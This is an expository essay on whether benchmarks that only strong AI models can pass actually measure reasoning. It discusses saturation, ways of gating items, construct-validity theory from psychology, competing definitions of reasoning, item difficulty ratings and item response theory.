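# Capability-gated evaluation: do benchmarks that only strong models pass measure reasoning?

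## Benchmarks that only strong models can pass, and the claim made for them

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI models to compare them. Each question or task, called an *item*, comes with an answer key or a small program that checks the answer. A model's *accuracy* is the share of items it gets right. Most well-known benchmarks now test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models read and write text in short pieces called tokens.

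A *capability-gated benchmark* is one whose makers choose, write or generate items so that weaker models fail them. People often read a high score on such a benchmark as a sign that the model can reason. Researchers use "reasoning" loosely, but *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) gives a workable definition: "the ability to draw inferences and conclusions from given information".

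"Strong" and "weak" are relative terms. A weak model is usually smaller, older or cheaper to run, and it scores low on most tests. Strength also depends on a setting, because many current systems are *reasoning models*, which write out their working at length before they answer, and the user can often choose how much they write. In *PetriBench*, Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardest level of a set of generated puzzles. It scored 31.3% at medium effort and 77.8% at the highest effort, so the same model can pass or fail a gate depending on the setting. Across models, though, more working does not reliably mean higher accuracy. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese-language logic benchmark, the two most accurate models typically wrote less than half as many tokens per item as GLM-5.3, which wrote the most.

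### Why the tests keep getting harder

Benchmarks wear out. *Saturation* is the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a number. They take the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, and divide the gap between them by its standard error, which is roughly how far the gap could move by chance on a test of that size:

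$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

An $S$ near 1 means the top five models' scores are too close to separate. For example, on a benchmark of 400 items, scores of 95% for the top model and 93% for the fifth give an $S$ of about 0.93. If the fifth model scores 80%, $S$ drops to about 0.11.

Of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an $S$ of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation. That count depends on how the formula treats test size. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, it treats a test of $n$ items as though it had only $\sqrt{n}$. When they removed that discount, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same saturation band, although the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed. The formula also gives a high $S$ when the best models cluster at a low score. They call this stagnation, and a new kind of model can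 end it.

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a cruder rule and found a similar pattern. They gathered 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their own models, and counted a benchmark as saturated once any model reached 80%. Of the 52, 27 were saturated. Among the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. Developers also tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their models did well on it.

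A fixed threshold such as 80% is probably the wrong test of whether a benchmark is finished. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compares a benchmark to a school exam, which should be kept as long as it still sorts students by skill, even if a few of them ace it. The people who need a harder test want to compare the best models with each other, and they build most of the new benchmarks. On HyperLogic, for example, seven leading models scored between 44.6% and 77.6%.

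Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a sound test saturates, with scores clustered near the top, models may have mastered the task. Saturation can also mean that the answers leaked into training data, or that developers tuned their models to one format over several years. Deveci and Ataman say that the cause is generally unknown. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, tests that their makers expected to stay hard for years now saturate in months. The best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions that its makers had screened against the models available at the time.

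### How BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced BIG-Bench Hard

The replacement of BIG-Bench Hard shows how a harder test comes about. BIG-Bench Hard is a selection of 23 of the more difficult tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. For a while it was the standard test of general reasoning in language models. Developers began to drop it from their reports after Anthropic reported in June 2024 that Claude 3.5 had scored 93.1% on it.

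Models had improved, but Kazemi and colleagues, most of them at Google, also list several weaknesses in the old test itself. Thirteen of the 23 tasks offered five answer options or fewer, so guessing alone earned a fair score. Some items had shortcuts. In a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, for example, three commands of one type always meant a triangle. The items were also short, about 700 characters on average, and took few steps to solve.

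The new test replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one in the same area. Sorting words alphabetically, for example, is replaced by a task that uses an alphabet with *r* and *p* swapped. Counting objects in a short list becomes counting them in a very long list full of distractors. To set the difficulty, Kazemi and colleagues used two reference models, one general-purpose and one reasoning, and aimed to bring both below 70% on each task. If the models still scored too high, the team added complications or replaced the task.

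On the finished benchmark, the best general-purpose model scored 23.9% and the best reasoning model scored 54.2%. The scores fall to 9.8% and 44.8% when averaged across tasks with the harmonic mean, which drops sharply if the score on any single task is very low.

An open model small enough for a workstation soon scored well on the benchmark. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* reports a score of 74.4%, well above the best score of 2025 by either average. Its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, scored 19.3% without a thinking mode. The benchmark still separates smaller models, since scores in the Gemma 4 family range from 21.9% for the smallest version to 74.4% for the 31B model.

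It is hard to say how much of the added difficulty comes from reasoning. The new sports task requires a lot of sports knowledge, and several other tasks make the model search through long inputs. Kazemi and colleagues count handling long inputs and finding buried details as reasoning skills. Someone with a narrower definition of reasoning would treat these as separate skills, and would be less likely to attribute the low scores to weak reasoning.

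That ambiguity is likely to grow, because the simple ways of making a test harder are running out. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay that the research group published in May 2026, the usual recipe had four ingredients:

- the items use only text;
- the answers are easy to grade;
- an expert can finish an item within several hours;
- human experts do better than the models.

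The essay calls this recipe obsolete. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that lasted unusually long as a test before saturating. The essay recommends giving up at least one ingredient. Epoch's staff tried this with a piece of IKEA furniture. They laid out and labelled the parts, gave models the manual, and asked them to name the step in which each part first appears. The best models scored around 40% on a task that seems to take a person well under half an hour. The essay also suggests long runs of card games, work that professional judges must grade, and unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check.

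These are sensible places to look for difficulty, although according to the essay such tests take more time and money. Their scores are also harder to interpret. A model can fail the furniture task because it misreads a photograph. A long run of games tests memory and consistency along with strategy, and if human judges do the grading, their taste affects the score. Dropping the text-only format or the short time limit creates headroom partly by adding demands other than reasoning.

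### Three ways to gate a test

The most direct way to gate a test is to write more questions than needed and discard those that models answer correctly. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, generated 2,200 candidate questions and tried them on four models. It kept the 1,013 that at most two models got right, then had them reviewed by hand, because a question that every model misses may be ambiguous or invalid as well as difficult. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which tests question answering over a large body of documents, used a similar method. It took the 246 questions left after earlier filters, removed those that two leading AI agents both answered correctly, and kept 133. Questions selected this way reflect what particular models could not do at the time of filtering.

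Alternatively, experts can write questions at graded levels. The best-known case is Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as running from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, and the fourth as research mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). That page covers a corrected edition, which fixed errors in 42% of the problems. Because the levels follow human education, they are less tied to the weaknesses of any one model, but what is hard for a person may not be hard for a model in the same way.

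The third method is to have a program generate puzzles of growing size, as Koussios and colleagues did for PetriBench. A Petri net is a diagram of a system in which circles hold counters. A move uses up counters in some circles and places new ones in others, and it is legal only if the circles it draws on hold enough. In one type of item, the model must work out how many different arrangements of counters a net can reach within a set number of moves. The generator makes Easy, Medium and Hard items by adding structure, and a program checks the answers. Since some items are yes-or-no questions, guessing earns about 25% overall. On the Hard level, Mistral Large 3 scored 23.8%, no better than guessing, while Claude Opus 5 scored 71.8%.

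Size does not guarantee difficulty, however. For *NOLLI*, a set of English and Korean puzzles, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tuned each puzzle generator until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored about 75% on Easy items, 50% on Medium and 25% on Hard. In 7 of the 15 puzzle types, the Hard puzzles were no larger than the Easy ones. Accuracy also fell from Easy to Hard in 255 of 300 pairings of other models with tasks, so the levels were not specific to the reference model. GPT-5.5 averaged 84.9% over the whole set, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, averaged 1.5%.

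### The inference from scores to reasoning

However the makers build the gate, the argument that usually follows has the same shape:

1. Weak models fail the benchmark.
2. Strong models pass it.
3. The difference responsible is reasoning.
4. So the benchmark measures reasoning.

Koussios and colleagues come close to making this argument. They found that PetriBench ranks 28 model configurations in almost the same order as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests (the rank correlation is 0.94). They call this "strong external validation" that the benchmark captures differences in reasoning capability. The agreement is evidence that PetriBench measures something general rather than an oddity of Petri nets. But strong models tend to be better than weak ones at nearly everything, so a test of almost any ability that improves with the others could produce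 a similar ranking.

The first two premises are mostly easy to check, but they prove less than they seem to. If the benchmark's makers removed every item that a weak model answered correctly, that model's low score on the remaining items reflects how they were selected. Passing is also a matter of degree. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on families of problems that can grow without limit while the skill needed to solve them stays the same. Strong models did reasonably well over a bounded range and then failed as the problems grew, so whether they passed depends on how large the tester made the problems.

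The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which has several rival explanations. Weak models may fail because the items are broken, because the items make side demands such as reading an image or keeping to an answer format, because the problems are so long that small slips add up, or because the models lack knowledge. Strong models may pass because they have memorised the answers or guessed luckily. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls accuracy "an underdetermined proxy for reasoning", meaning that different processes can produce the same score.

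Careful design can rule out some rival explanations for a benchmark's scores, and PetriBench does this better than many tests. Its items are compact and contain all the information needed to solve them, and a generator can keep producing fresh ones, so missing knowledge and memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of the results. The jump in GPT-5.6 Sol's score from medium to highest effort is further evidence against missing knowledge, because the model had the same knowledge at both settings and only had more room to work at the higher one. The jump fits the view that the puzzles test reasoning, but it fits about as well with the view that they test whether a model can keep a long record without making a slip.

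## What it takes for a test to measure reasoning

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. A personality test produces a score that correlates with various other things, but nobody can directly observe what in the person the score reflects. Psychologists call the ability or trait that a tester wants to measure a *construct*, which here is usually reasoning. *Construct validity* is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that construct.

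A test needs construct validity when no outside standard is good enough to check it against, as with tests of anxiety or reasoning. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of the idea. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks doesn't need it, because the employer only cares whether the scores predict who does well in the job, and can check that. Job performance is then the *criterion*, the outside standard for the test.

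Cronbach and Meehl give an invented example. Scores on a test, X, correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Someone proposes that X measures proneness to anxiety, but it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, and it has almost no relation to social class or career aims. The lack of those last two relations is the strongest evidence against ambition, because a test of ambition should have shown them. A benchmark score reported with only a list of which models passed is as ambiguous as the sweating result alone, because it doesn't settle whether the benchmark measures reasoning or something else.

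### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other things. They call the whole system of laws a *nomological network*. The laws can link observable quantities to each other, constructs to observable quantities, or constructs to one another. Cronbach and Meehl use temperature to show how such a network grows. People first felt that some objects were hotter than others. The mercury thermometer roughly agreed with touch but gave more regular results, and the theory of moving molecules later explained why. By then, scientists trusted the thermometer more than the sense of touch they had first checked it against.

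On this account, a gated benchmark measures reasoning only if someone has stated what reasoning should be associated with and then found those associations in the scores. For the Petri net puzzles of PetriBench, the predictions might be that models with high scores also do well on very different logic puzzles, that scores rise when a model has more room to work, and that they barely change when it can consult an encyclopedia. If a prediction fails, the benchmark may not measure reasoning, the theory of reasoning may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. If the predictions hold, the interpretation stands for now, though Cronbach and Meehl say that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated".

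The psychologist Samuel Messick shifted attention from the construct to the claims people make about a score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argues that validity belongs to the meaning of a score, not to the test itself, so the same test can support one claim and fail to support another. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turns this into a procedure in which evaluators write out every inference and assumption between the test-taker's responses and the conclusion, then judge how plausible each one is.

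Take the claim that Claude Opus 5 reasons better than Mistral Large 3 because it scored far higher on PetriBench's Hard level. It needs at least these steps:

1. The checker marks the answers correctly.
2. The gap would hold up on other Petri nets.
3. Skill with Petri nets stands for skill at reasoning in general.
4. Mistral Large 3 failed because of weak reasoning and not because of something else in the task.

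PetriBench's automatic checker and puzzle generator give good support for the first two steps. Steps 3 and 4 need other evidence. The more modest claim that Claude Opus 5 is better at working out what a Petri net can do needs only the first two steps and is already fairly safe.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues instead that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other tests don't establish this, so the paper calls for research on how the attribute affects the scores. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, criticizes the alternative of relying on a nomological network. It argues that psychological theories are so loose that they provide only "nomological sketchwork", which fits too many interpretations to define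 a concept.

The causal account is the hardest for a benchmark to satisfy. Reasoning ability would have to be some property of the models that differs between, say, GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, and a researcher would have to show that this difference causes the gap in their scores. The cleanest way to show this would be to change only that property in one model and see whether the score changes, but the researcher would first have to identify the property.

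The three accounts define validity differently, but under all of them, the fact that weak models fail a benchmark and strong models pass it is not enough evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning.

### The case for the network account

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues that AI researchers should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's version, and that the causal account commits its users to something they can't currently defend. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Research on the internal workings of models might one day clarify this, but so far it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. A defender of the causal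 account could say that the ability simply is the behaviour, but that would mean giving up the causal claim, because doing well on one kind of task doesn't cause a model to do well on another.

Freiesleben complains that Messick and Kane explain how to defend a conclusion about reasoning but offer little help on what reasoning is. Kane accepts that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a supporting network. Such networks are also more practical for models than for people. Psychologists struggle to fill in their networks because they can't easily give the same people test after test, whereas running another benchmark on the same model is easy.

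Freiesleben's proposal starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human mental abilities with three layers. At the bottom are narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism. In the middle are broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, processing speed and long-term retrieval. At the top is a single general factor, which explains why people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Freiesleben proposes that researchers build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the relevant ones into a reasoning score, and compare the pattern of scores across many models with what the theory predicts. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores (a *convergent* check) and correlate only weakly with emotional intelligence scores (a *discriminant* check).

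The discriminant check looks like the hard part. If strong models beat weak ones at nearly everything, every reasoning benchmark will also correlate with a test of emotional intelligence. Freiesleben allows that the network for language models may differ from the human one. That's fair, but a network in which all scores rise together can't do much to distinguish reasoning from related abilities. Experiments that vary a single model's time, information or question format seem more promising here than comparisons between models.

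Schimmack observes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben is therefore asking AI researchers to do something that most psychologists have skipped. This is a reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't count against Freiesleben's account.

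The network account seems the best of the three as a working standard for benchmarks, mainly because researchers can start working on it now. It can't answer Borsboom and colleagues' objection that something other than reasoning could produce the right pattern of correlations. Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure does exist, it should produce those correlations, so a benchmark that lacks them fails on either account.

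### Measuring too much and measuring too little

Messick describes two ways a score can go wrong. The first, *construct-irrelevant variance*, occurs when scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, if the language of a history exam is so convoluted that poor readers fail questions whose answers they know, their scores will underestimate their knowledge of history. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty, which can be shortened to *spurious difficulty*. Construct-irrelevant variance can also raise scores, as when some test-takers have already read the passage in a comprehension test.

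The second threat is *construct underrepresentation*, where the test leaves out important parts of the construct. A benchmark presented as a test of reasoning but containing only number sequences would be an example, because it includes no deduction or planning.

Gating can make both problems worse. A filter that keeps whatever weak models get wrong, regardless of why, also keeps questions whose difficulty has nothing to do with reasoning. It also removes the kinds of reasoning that weak models can already do. If a small model can handle simple syllogisms, the finished test will have none, and it will cover less of reasoning than the original pool did. This loss of coverage does little harm when the test is used to compare the best models. It matters more when someone takes a low score to mean that a model cannot reason, since the test has left out the reasoning that the model can do.

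### What separating strong from weak models shows

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument for gated benchmarks, that weak models fail and strong models pass, are what psychologists call *known-groups evidence*, which shows that a test separates groups that people already believe to differ in the construct. Cronbach and Meehl accept this as legitimate support. Their example is Thurstone and Chave's scale of attitudes towards the church, on which churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently, as expected. Attendance is not the same as attitude, but similar scores for the two groups would have cast serious doubt on the scale's validity.

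The comparison was informative because it could have gone badly. With *adversarial filtering*, where the makers keep only the items that one or more chosen models get wrong, that risk disappears for those models. The results of models that played no part in the filtering can still count as evidence, but usually not as much evidence for reasoning in particular. A standard rule of probability shows why:

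$$\frac{P(\text{reasoning} \mid \text{gap})}{P(\text{rival} \mid \text{gap})} = \frac{P(\text{reasoning})}{P(\text{rival})} \times \frac{P(\text{gap} \mid \text{reasoning})}{P(\text{gap} \mid \text{rival})}$$

Suppose a benchmark measures either reasoning or something else, such as knowledge, and that both possibilities are equally likely at first. If strong models are 95% likely to beat weak ones when the benchmark measures reasoning and 90% likely when it measures knowledge, then a win by the strong models raises the probability that it measures reasoning from 50% to about 51%. These numbers are made up, but the two likelihoods will be close whenever strong models both reason better and know more.

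Another example is a quiz that asks for the names of rare minerals, given their chemical formulas. The maker writes 1,000 questions, tries them on a small model and discards those it answers correctly. On the remaining questions, the small model scores close to zero. A large model, which trained on more text and can retain more of it, scores 70%. Weak models fail this quiz and strong models pass it, so premises 1 and 2 hold, yet hardly any question requires an inference. The quiz would probably also rank a long list of models sensibly, so its agreement with a general ranking wouldn't reveal that it fails to measure reasoning.

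Experiments could show that the mineral quiz tests recall rather than reasoning. If the small model scores much higher with a mineral handbook to consult, it was failing for lack of facts. Giving the large model more time to work should make little difference, because an arbitrary name can't be worked out by reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scores much higher on PetriBench at higher effort, which distinguishes those puzzles from the mineral quiz. The gap between strong and weak models could not distinguish them on its own.

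Cronbach and Meehl recommend experiments of this sort. For example, if coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves the pupil's schoolwork, the result supports the test. If only the score goes up, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. They also suggest watching people as they work. If students taking a mathematics test go wrong mostly by misreading the questions, a low score doesn't show that they are weak at mathematics.

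### Tests that psychologists built by sorting patients

Psychologists have built tests by selecting items that separate groups. The best known is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire whose makers chose items that psychiatric patients and other people answered differently, regardless of what the items were about. They based one scale, Pd, on hospital patients diagnosed with "Psychopathic personality, asocial and amoral type".

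The items had not been chosen for their content, so their content was a poor guide to what a high score meant. Cronbach and Meehl list the strange mix of high scorers that later studies found. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher than other hunters, and high-school students whose classmates judged them least responsible scored higher than those judged most responsible. Professional actors also had raised scores, as did nurses whose supervisors described them as unafraid of mental patients. Cronbach and Meehl invite the reader to write one description of behaviour that covers both "trigger-happy hunters and Broadway actors".

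Clinicians who knew the MMPI could have predicted most of these results, and Cronbach and Meehl count the correct predictions as support for a rough theory of what Pd measures, rather than concluding that the scale is worthless. A test can therefore still be useful when its items were selected by how well they separate groups, but other research has to establish what its score means.

An adversarial filter requires only that certain models get an item wrong, so it can keep items that no model passes, which don't distinguish between models. The MMPI's makers had a stricter requirement, that two groups answer an item differently. The makers of the Pd scale also checked it on patients other than those who had supplied the items. A benchmark's developers can do the equivalent by reporting results for models that had no role in setting its difficulty, as Choi and colleagues did for their NOLLI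 puzzles.

Intelligence testing offers a more hopeful precedent. Binet's scale first won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions of them. Cronbach and Meehl note that by 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists believed the test and looked for what had misled the teachers. A gated benchmark could likewise start by agreeing with the common view of which models are strong and later become a reason to revise that view, provided that enough other predictions based on its scores had come true by then.

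Too close a match with the groups is also a warning sign. Cronbach and Meehl say that an intelligence item that correlates 0.95 with age among schoolchildren "would surely be suspect", since children of the same age differ in intelligence. PetriBench's correlation of 0.94 with a general index of model ability raises a similar but milder concern, because tests of related abilities ought to agree. If the puzzles measure reasoning in particular, at least a few models should score much better or worse on them than their general ability suggests.

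### Competing definitions of reasoning

A test of reasoning needs a definition of reasoning, but many benchmark makers give none or choose one that others would dispute. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and searched the titles and abstracts for language model benchmarks, which left 2,189. An AI model screened out the clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522, and 29 experts selected 445 for full review. The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark, including what it claimed to measure and how.

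Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Across the whole set, 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely agreed definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

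These numbers are a rough guide to academic practice. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It ends before most current gated benchmarks appeared, and those may be better or worse.

An example item from Freiesleben can illustrate what difference a definition makes. The test-taker has to continue the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The expected answer is 21, because each number is the sum of the two before it.

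Kazemi and colleagues define reasoning as drawing inferences and conclusions from given information. The number-sequence item tests reasoning by this definition, because the solver has to infer the next number from the ones given. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, continuing a sequence is one narrow task that contributes to reasoning, so success counts only a little toward being a good reasoner, and a model that could do nothing else would not be one.

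A third definition depends on how the model got its answer. Bean and colleagues suggest that where people can't agree on what a term covers, it helps to say what it excludes, and their example is that "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". The test item here uses the Fibonacci sequence, which will have appeared many times in any large language model's training data, so on this definition a correct answer is almost no evidence of reasoning. A correct answer on a made-up sequence with an equally simple rule would be much better evidence, although the two items would count the same under the other two definitions.

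The definitions differ in what they exclude, not only in how strict they are. One task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, for example, is to count the objects of a certain kind in a very long list full of distractors. If the list is new, the rule against memorised answers doesn't exclude the task. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory does, because keeping a running count looks more like working memory than reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues, who define reasoning more broadly, would accept it.

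Messick ran into the same difficulty in education. Skill at communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct in the standards of the American mathematics teachers' council. In an earlier example from Cronbach and Meehl, one person takes aggressiveness to mean assaulting people and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl said the test's maker must state the theory clearly enough for others to accept or reject it, and that anyone who rejects it must validate the test anew.

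That seems the right standard for benchmarks too. It requires makers to say what they mean by reasoning and readers not to substitute a broader meaning, but it doesn't require everyone to agree on a definition. Bean and colleagues' discussion of GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, is an example. GSM8K's makers say that it is useful for probing informal reasoning, and that its difficulty comes from a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but ask for more clarity where people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

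### Whether prediction is enough

One could argue that if a benchmark predicts which models will do useful work, it hardly matters whether it measures reasoning. Psychologists debated this about their own tests in the 1950s. Cronbach and Meehl quote Anne Anastasi, who wrote that to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion "is pure speculation".

For some purposes the objection is right. Messick concedes that when the only aim is to predict performance in a job that requires both reading skill and subject knowledge, a test that mixes the two is fine, and reading skill is no longer irrelevant. A company that wants a model to fill in tax forms can try several models on tax forms, or use a benchmark whose scores have tracked how well models fill them in, without making any claim about reasoning.

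Cronbach and Meehl argue that people who use tests rarely stick to one fixed situation. A counsellor has to predict how someone will cope in circumstances where nobody has correlated test scores with outcomes, and so needs some idea of what the score reflects. The same is true for AI models, which companies keep retraining and people keep putting to new uses.

Among existing models, scores on the mineral quiz might predict success with tax forms quite well, because the strong models are better at both. If a developer then trained a small model on a mineral handbook, its quiz score would rise sharply, but it would fill out tax forms as badly as before. The correlation alone gives no reason to expect this, but anyone who knew that the quiz measured recall of mineral names would have expected it.

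## What it means for a question to be difficult

The mineral quiz is difficult for a small model and for most people, but takes almost no reasoning. "Difficult" can mean several things. An item is hard for models if many of them fail it. It is hard for people if it comes from a high grade level in school, if experts rate it as hard or if a specialist needs a long time to solve it. It can also demand a lot of a particular ability, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of chemistry, whoever attempts it. The makers of gated benchmarks usually select items that are hard for models.

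### Items that are hard for people but not for models

One question labeled postgraduate in GPQA-Extended, a larger version of the GPQA science question set, asks for a distinctive feature of High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering, a way of coating surfaces. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that it falls in the easiest tenth of the set for language models. The correct option says that the method generates short, intense plasma pulses, which a reader could guess from the words "High Power Impulse". The question is therefore hard by its human label but easy for models, and it requires at most specialist knowledge and hardly any reasoning.

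A third-grade question shows the opposite pattern. Pupils have to say what happens to a rolling ball when something pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The answer, that it speeds up, is obvious, yet the question falls in the hardest tenth of its set, and two large models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, got it wrong.

Kordi and colleagues took these examples from a large comparison. They collected published results for more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets, estimated every item's difficulty from which models passed it, and compared the estimates with human measures such as grade level and number of solution steps. Most of the correlations were weak, and on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, they were around zero or negative. The correlation between the number of solution steps and difficulty for models was 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.08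 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH items in the comparison all came from the top difficulty level, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

Studies that start from human test data also find only a loose relation between an item's difficulty for people and its difficulty for models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared models' chances of answering an item correctly with the share of people who did. Even on the set of items where the two matched best, the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.56, depending on the model.

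Asking a model which items are hard doesn't solve the problem for benchmark makers. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested whether language models could predict how difficult people had found items from a large reading and writing test. All the models had trouble identifying the hard items, and GPT 5.4, the most advanced, tended to underestimate difficulty. A model that can easily answer nearly every item seems to be bad at predicting which ones other test-takers will find hard.

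### Rating what an item demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, proposed rating the demands of each item directly. Their system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and finding the relevant information, so "demand" here includes the demand for reasoning. Five cover branches of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, measure how unusual an item is and how long a fully competent person would need for it. A separate figure measures how hard the answer is to guess.

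A puzzle about which conclusions follow from four statements about overlapping groups might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds. A story in which a child looks for a marble that someone has moved might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The volume scale is useful for judging harder versions of old tests. Zhou and colleagues describe an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. It is much harder than a single addition but requires the same level of quantitative reasoning. They consider combining questions this way a common trick for making benchmarks harder.

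GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, using written instructions with three example items for each level. Five people also rated a sample of the items, and the model's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rating items this way is a more specific task than guessing how hard they will be for someone else, which may be why the model did it better.

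Once the items have ratings, a model's ability on a scale is the level at which it passes half the items, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for natural science knowledge, and its average accuracy on the items behind that estimate was 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level 5 items 500 times would lower the average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Adding more hard items of the same kind to any test likewise lowers a model's accuracy, even though the model is no worse.

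The ratings also show how often benchmarks mix abilities. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also requires considerable competence on most of the other scales. In a later essay promoting the system, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were meant to measure with those that the ratings supported. The best match was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero. A benchmark can score zero even if its items require reasoning, because the method also marks it down for demanding too many other things or covering too narrow a range of levels.

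The best evidence for the ratings is that they predict failures. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the ratings and tested it on new benchmarks. Given one item that a model passed and one that it failed, the predictor gave the passed item a higher chance of being passed about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also did better than predictors based on the questions' text. Still, a rater can only record demands that the scales cover. The question about the rolling ball would probably get low ratings on all of them, so the ratings would wrongly predict that large models pass it.

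### Item response theory

Researchers who want to measure how hard an item is for models often use *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and item difficulties together from who passed what. The simplest version gives each model an ability, $\theta$, and each item a difficulty, $b$, on the same scale:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

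The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability $\theta$ equals the item's difficulty $b$ passes half the time. If $b = 3$, a model with $\theta = 0$ passes about 5% of the time and a model with $\theta = 2$ about 27%.

The analyst cannot observe ability ($\theta$) or difficulty ($b$) directly, so a program estimates them from a table of which models passed which items. It searches for the values that make those results most probable. The formula uses only the difference between $\theta$ and $b$, so adding 10 to every $\theta$ and every $b$ would not change any predicted probability. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero point, such as the models' average ability.

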